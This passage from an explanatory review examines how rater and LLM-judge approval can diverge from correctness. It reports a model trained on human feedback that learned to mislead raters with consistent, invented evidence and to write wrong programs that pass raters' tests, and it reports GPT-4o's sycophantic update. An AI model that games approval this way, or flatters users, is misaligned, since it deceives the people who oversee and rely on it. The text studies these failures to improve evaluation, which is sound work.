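Correctness barely changed, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than a coin toss. Their comments suggest why. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing.

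The later paper *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?* casts doubt on much of this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious bugs. The training set-up had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The policy couldn't find the right answer in those examples, so it could raise its reward only by being persuasive.

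Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes. With a newer model and small changes to make the set-up more realistic, the reward hacking disappeared. When they also fixed the bugs, training greatly improved the model's correctness. They didn't rerun the other two experiments, but about 35% of the programming prompts had been cut short too. The original figures are therefore weak evidence about how often normal training leads models to mislead people, though they do show what can happen when a model is rewarded for approval on questions it can't answer. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

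Wen and colleagues' programming reward correlated more strongly with human ratings than true correctness did, and this result doesn't depend on the training. They needed an automatic substitute for human ratings and had noticed that raters usually tried only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, although the full set averaged 34. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another, while true correctness had a correlation of 0.49. A developer who chose between the full set and the two simplest tests by agreement with people would have picked the two simplest tests.

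### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that caused it to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

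Before launch, the model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described that as "the wrong call".

This is a company's account of its own mistake. It gives no figures, and several changes happened at once, so we can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The account does show that user approval can mislead a company deciding whether to launch a model.

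The episode also fits the case for considered preferences. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A person can enjoy having ChatGPT agree with a decision and regret that decision a month later. Asking users again later might have produced better labels, except from users who never found out that the advice was bad.

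### Testing a judge with small edits

If agreement can't show that a judge measures the right thing, researchers can change the thing itself and see whether the verdict changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, did this for one property, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. They call such a property a construct, and a judge has construct validity if its verdicts follow the construct and not something that merely tends to accompany it. They measured two shares:

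invariance = share of edits that keep the meaning after which the verdict stays the same

sensitivity = share of edits that change the meaning after which the verdict changes

A judge that gives every answer the same verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. It would pass any test that only measures whether length, formatting or word order affects the verdict.

Suppose a paper's evidence supports the claim that a method may improve performance in one river basin. One kind of edit widens the claim's scope, for example to all basins. Another states the claim more strongly, for example by saying that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance. The neutral edits changed the formatting, word order or level of formality.

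Three people labelled 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence was the original, and they had to quote the words that went too far. The test included only edits whose effect a majority agreed on. Seven judges then scored the sentences, which covered four domains. For each judge, Chen and colleagues chose a cut-off score that kept invariance at 0.90 or higher.

At those cut-offs, the judges changed their verdicts on average after 5.5% of the neutral edits (invariance 0.945) and 31.9% of the edits that made a claim too strong (sensitivity 0.319). The difference between these rates, 0.26, can be read like Youden's J, where a judge that changes its verdicts at random scores zero. The difference was 0.48 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive of the seven judges, and 0.07 for Llama 4 Scout, the least sensitive.

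All seven judges noticed wider scope more often than stronger commitment (sensitivity of 0.383 against 0.262). They were worst at noticing the removal of a word such as "may" (0.210). The human annotators agreed about equally well on both kinds of edit, so the judges' difficulty with stronger commitment wasn't simply because those edits were less clear. Like the crowdworkers, the judges seem to give too little weight to unjustified confidence.

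The low average has possible explanations besides poor understanding. A judge may lower its score for an exaggerated claim without crossing the cut-off. All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better. The results also cover only one construct, and the invariance figure leaves out edits that added length because the annotators couldn't agree on whether those changed the meaning. Sensitivity to length is one of the best-known weaknesses of LLM judges.

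Chen and colleagues also tested the labels that researchers use to validate judges. They trained simple classifiers on surface features such as length, punctuation and short sequences of characters. On pairs from MT-bench, these classifiers matched 67.4% of the human votes. With ties left out, the labellers agreed with one another about 81% of the time, so the classifiers came within about 14 percentage points of a typical person without understanding the content. This doesn't prove that people voted for length or formatting, since stronger models may have written longer and tidier answers as well as better ones.

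Attempts to remove such cues can create new ones. RewardBench was designed to prevent judges from scoring well by favouring long answers, but the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of its pairs. RM-Bench includes each answer in several styles, and the surface classifiers reached only 54.7% accuracy on it.

### When judges agree with one another

Developers without enough human labels sometimes use several LLM judges and trust the verdicts they agree on. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. GPT-5.4 analysed each case, then three senior law students and three LLM judges rated the analyses against the court's reasoning.

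The judges agreed with each other more than the students did when rating how thoroughly the analysis covered each legal step (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09). But each judge's ratings correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid, because they follow a pattern of their own.

The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. The students gave ratings within one point of each other 87% of the time, but nearly all their ratings were high, which leaves alpha little variation to work with. Treating 0.09 as the reliability of one student, the reliability of the average of three is

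3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23

and even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only about √0.23, or 0.48, with that average. A judge at 0.33 is closer to the maximum than it first appears. For how concise the analyses were, the judges agreed with one another no better than the students did (0.08 against 0.11). Both groups also ranked the three prompts used to produce the analyses in the same order. The study shows that agreement among judges can be much higher than agreement among people, but it can't show who was right.

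Judges can also agree because they all answer the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which AI agents planned a trip together and one had the wrong destination. When the agents could read each other's messages, the judge's hallucination score rose from 0.289 to 0.554, and an earlier analysis concluded that the error was spreading. But the judge had counted every mention of a wrong fact as a hallucination, even when an agent was pointing out a teammate's mistake.

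Three newer judges labelled the messages again, separating an agent's own claims from those it attributed to someone else. Most of the increase reappeared when every mention was counted (+0.20), but there was no clear effect when only the agents' own claims were counted (−0.02). People haven't yet checked these labels, and some later runs found a small increase, so a little of the error may have spread. Still, a judge can follow its instructions perfectly and agree with raters who had the same instructions, even when the score doesn't measure what the researcher wanted to know.

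*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir et al., 2025) recommends checking LLM outputs against human judgment. It also notes that combining human judges, LLM judges and other evidence makes a finding more credible but doesn't prove that any one judge is valid. The other evidence adds most when it is unlikely to contain the same errors as the judges, so a record of what happened afterwards probably adds more than a second judge trained on similar labels.

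### Better raters, more time and better checks

Expert raters can reduce errors that come from a lack of knowledge. In Hosking and colleagues' study, researchers who checked carefully found about 11 times as many factual errors in assertive answers as the crowdworkers did. An economist would also be unlikely to accept the backwards answer about bond purchases. But experts cost more, and they share the mistaken beliefs of their field. If they reduced the shared error from 15% of pairs to 5%, a judge that copied them would be right 95% of the time. The reward would do less damage, but it would still favour copying, because that judge would score 100% on agreement and a judge that was always right would score 95%.

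Giving raters more time helps when they could find the answer but have to guess because they are rushed. The passages in Wen and colleagues' question task averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take around 15 minutes to read, and raters had only three minutes. The answer key came from people with no time limit, so "correct" in that experiment meant what careful readers agreed on. This supports using human judgment as the standard when conditions are good. But more time doesn't help when the answer depends on facts the rater hasn't been given. It also makes each label more expensive, so a fixed budget buys fewer of them.

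Tools let raters check more, provided the raters use them well. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia, but the workers still missed most of the errors. Wen and colleagues let raters run the model's programs and write their own tests. After the model was trained, some of its wrong programs passed every test the raters wrote, and its code was harder to read.

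Another model can help a rater by pointing to the right line of code or the right source. Debate training gives an LLM judge similar help. In both cases, a persuasive critic can also make a correct answer look wrong. Reading the policy's internal activations would avoid relying on persuasion. Wen and colleagues tried this with a method that had detected planted bad code almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on the model they trained themselves.

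A reward based on checkable outcomes doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the answers improved, and the remaining wrong ones misled raters far less often. But the check has to cover what matters, because a program can pass two easy tests and fail the other 32. Outcome checks can't measure whether an explanation was clear or a letter was kind, so those qualities still need human labels.

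A correct outcome doesn't show that the reasoning was sound either. In Raina and colleagues' study, the thoroughness of GPT-5.4's analysis barely correlated with whether it correctly predicted the court's decision (r = 0.08). Its predictions were right in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on the prompt. The court had found a violation in 77% of the cases, so a model could get nearly the same reward by answering "violation" every time without reading the facts.
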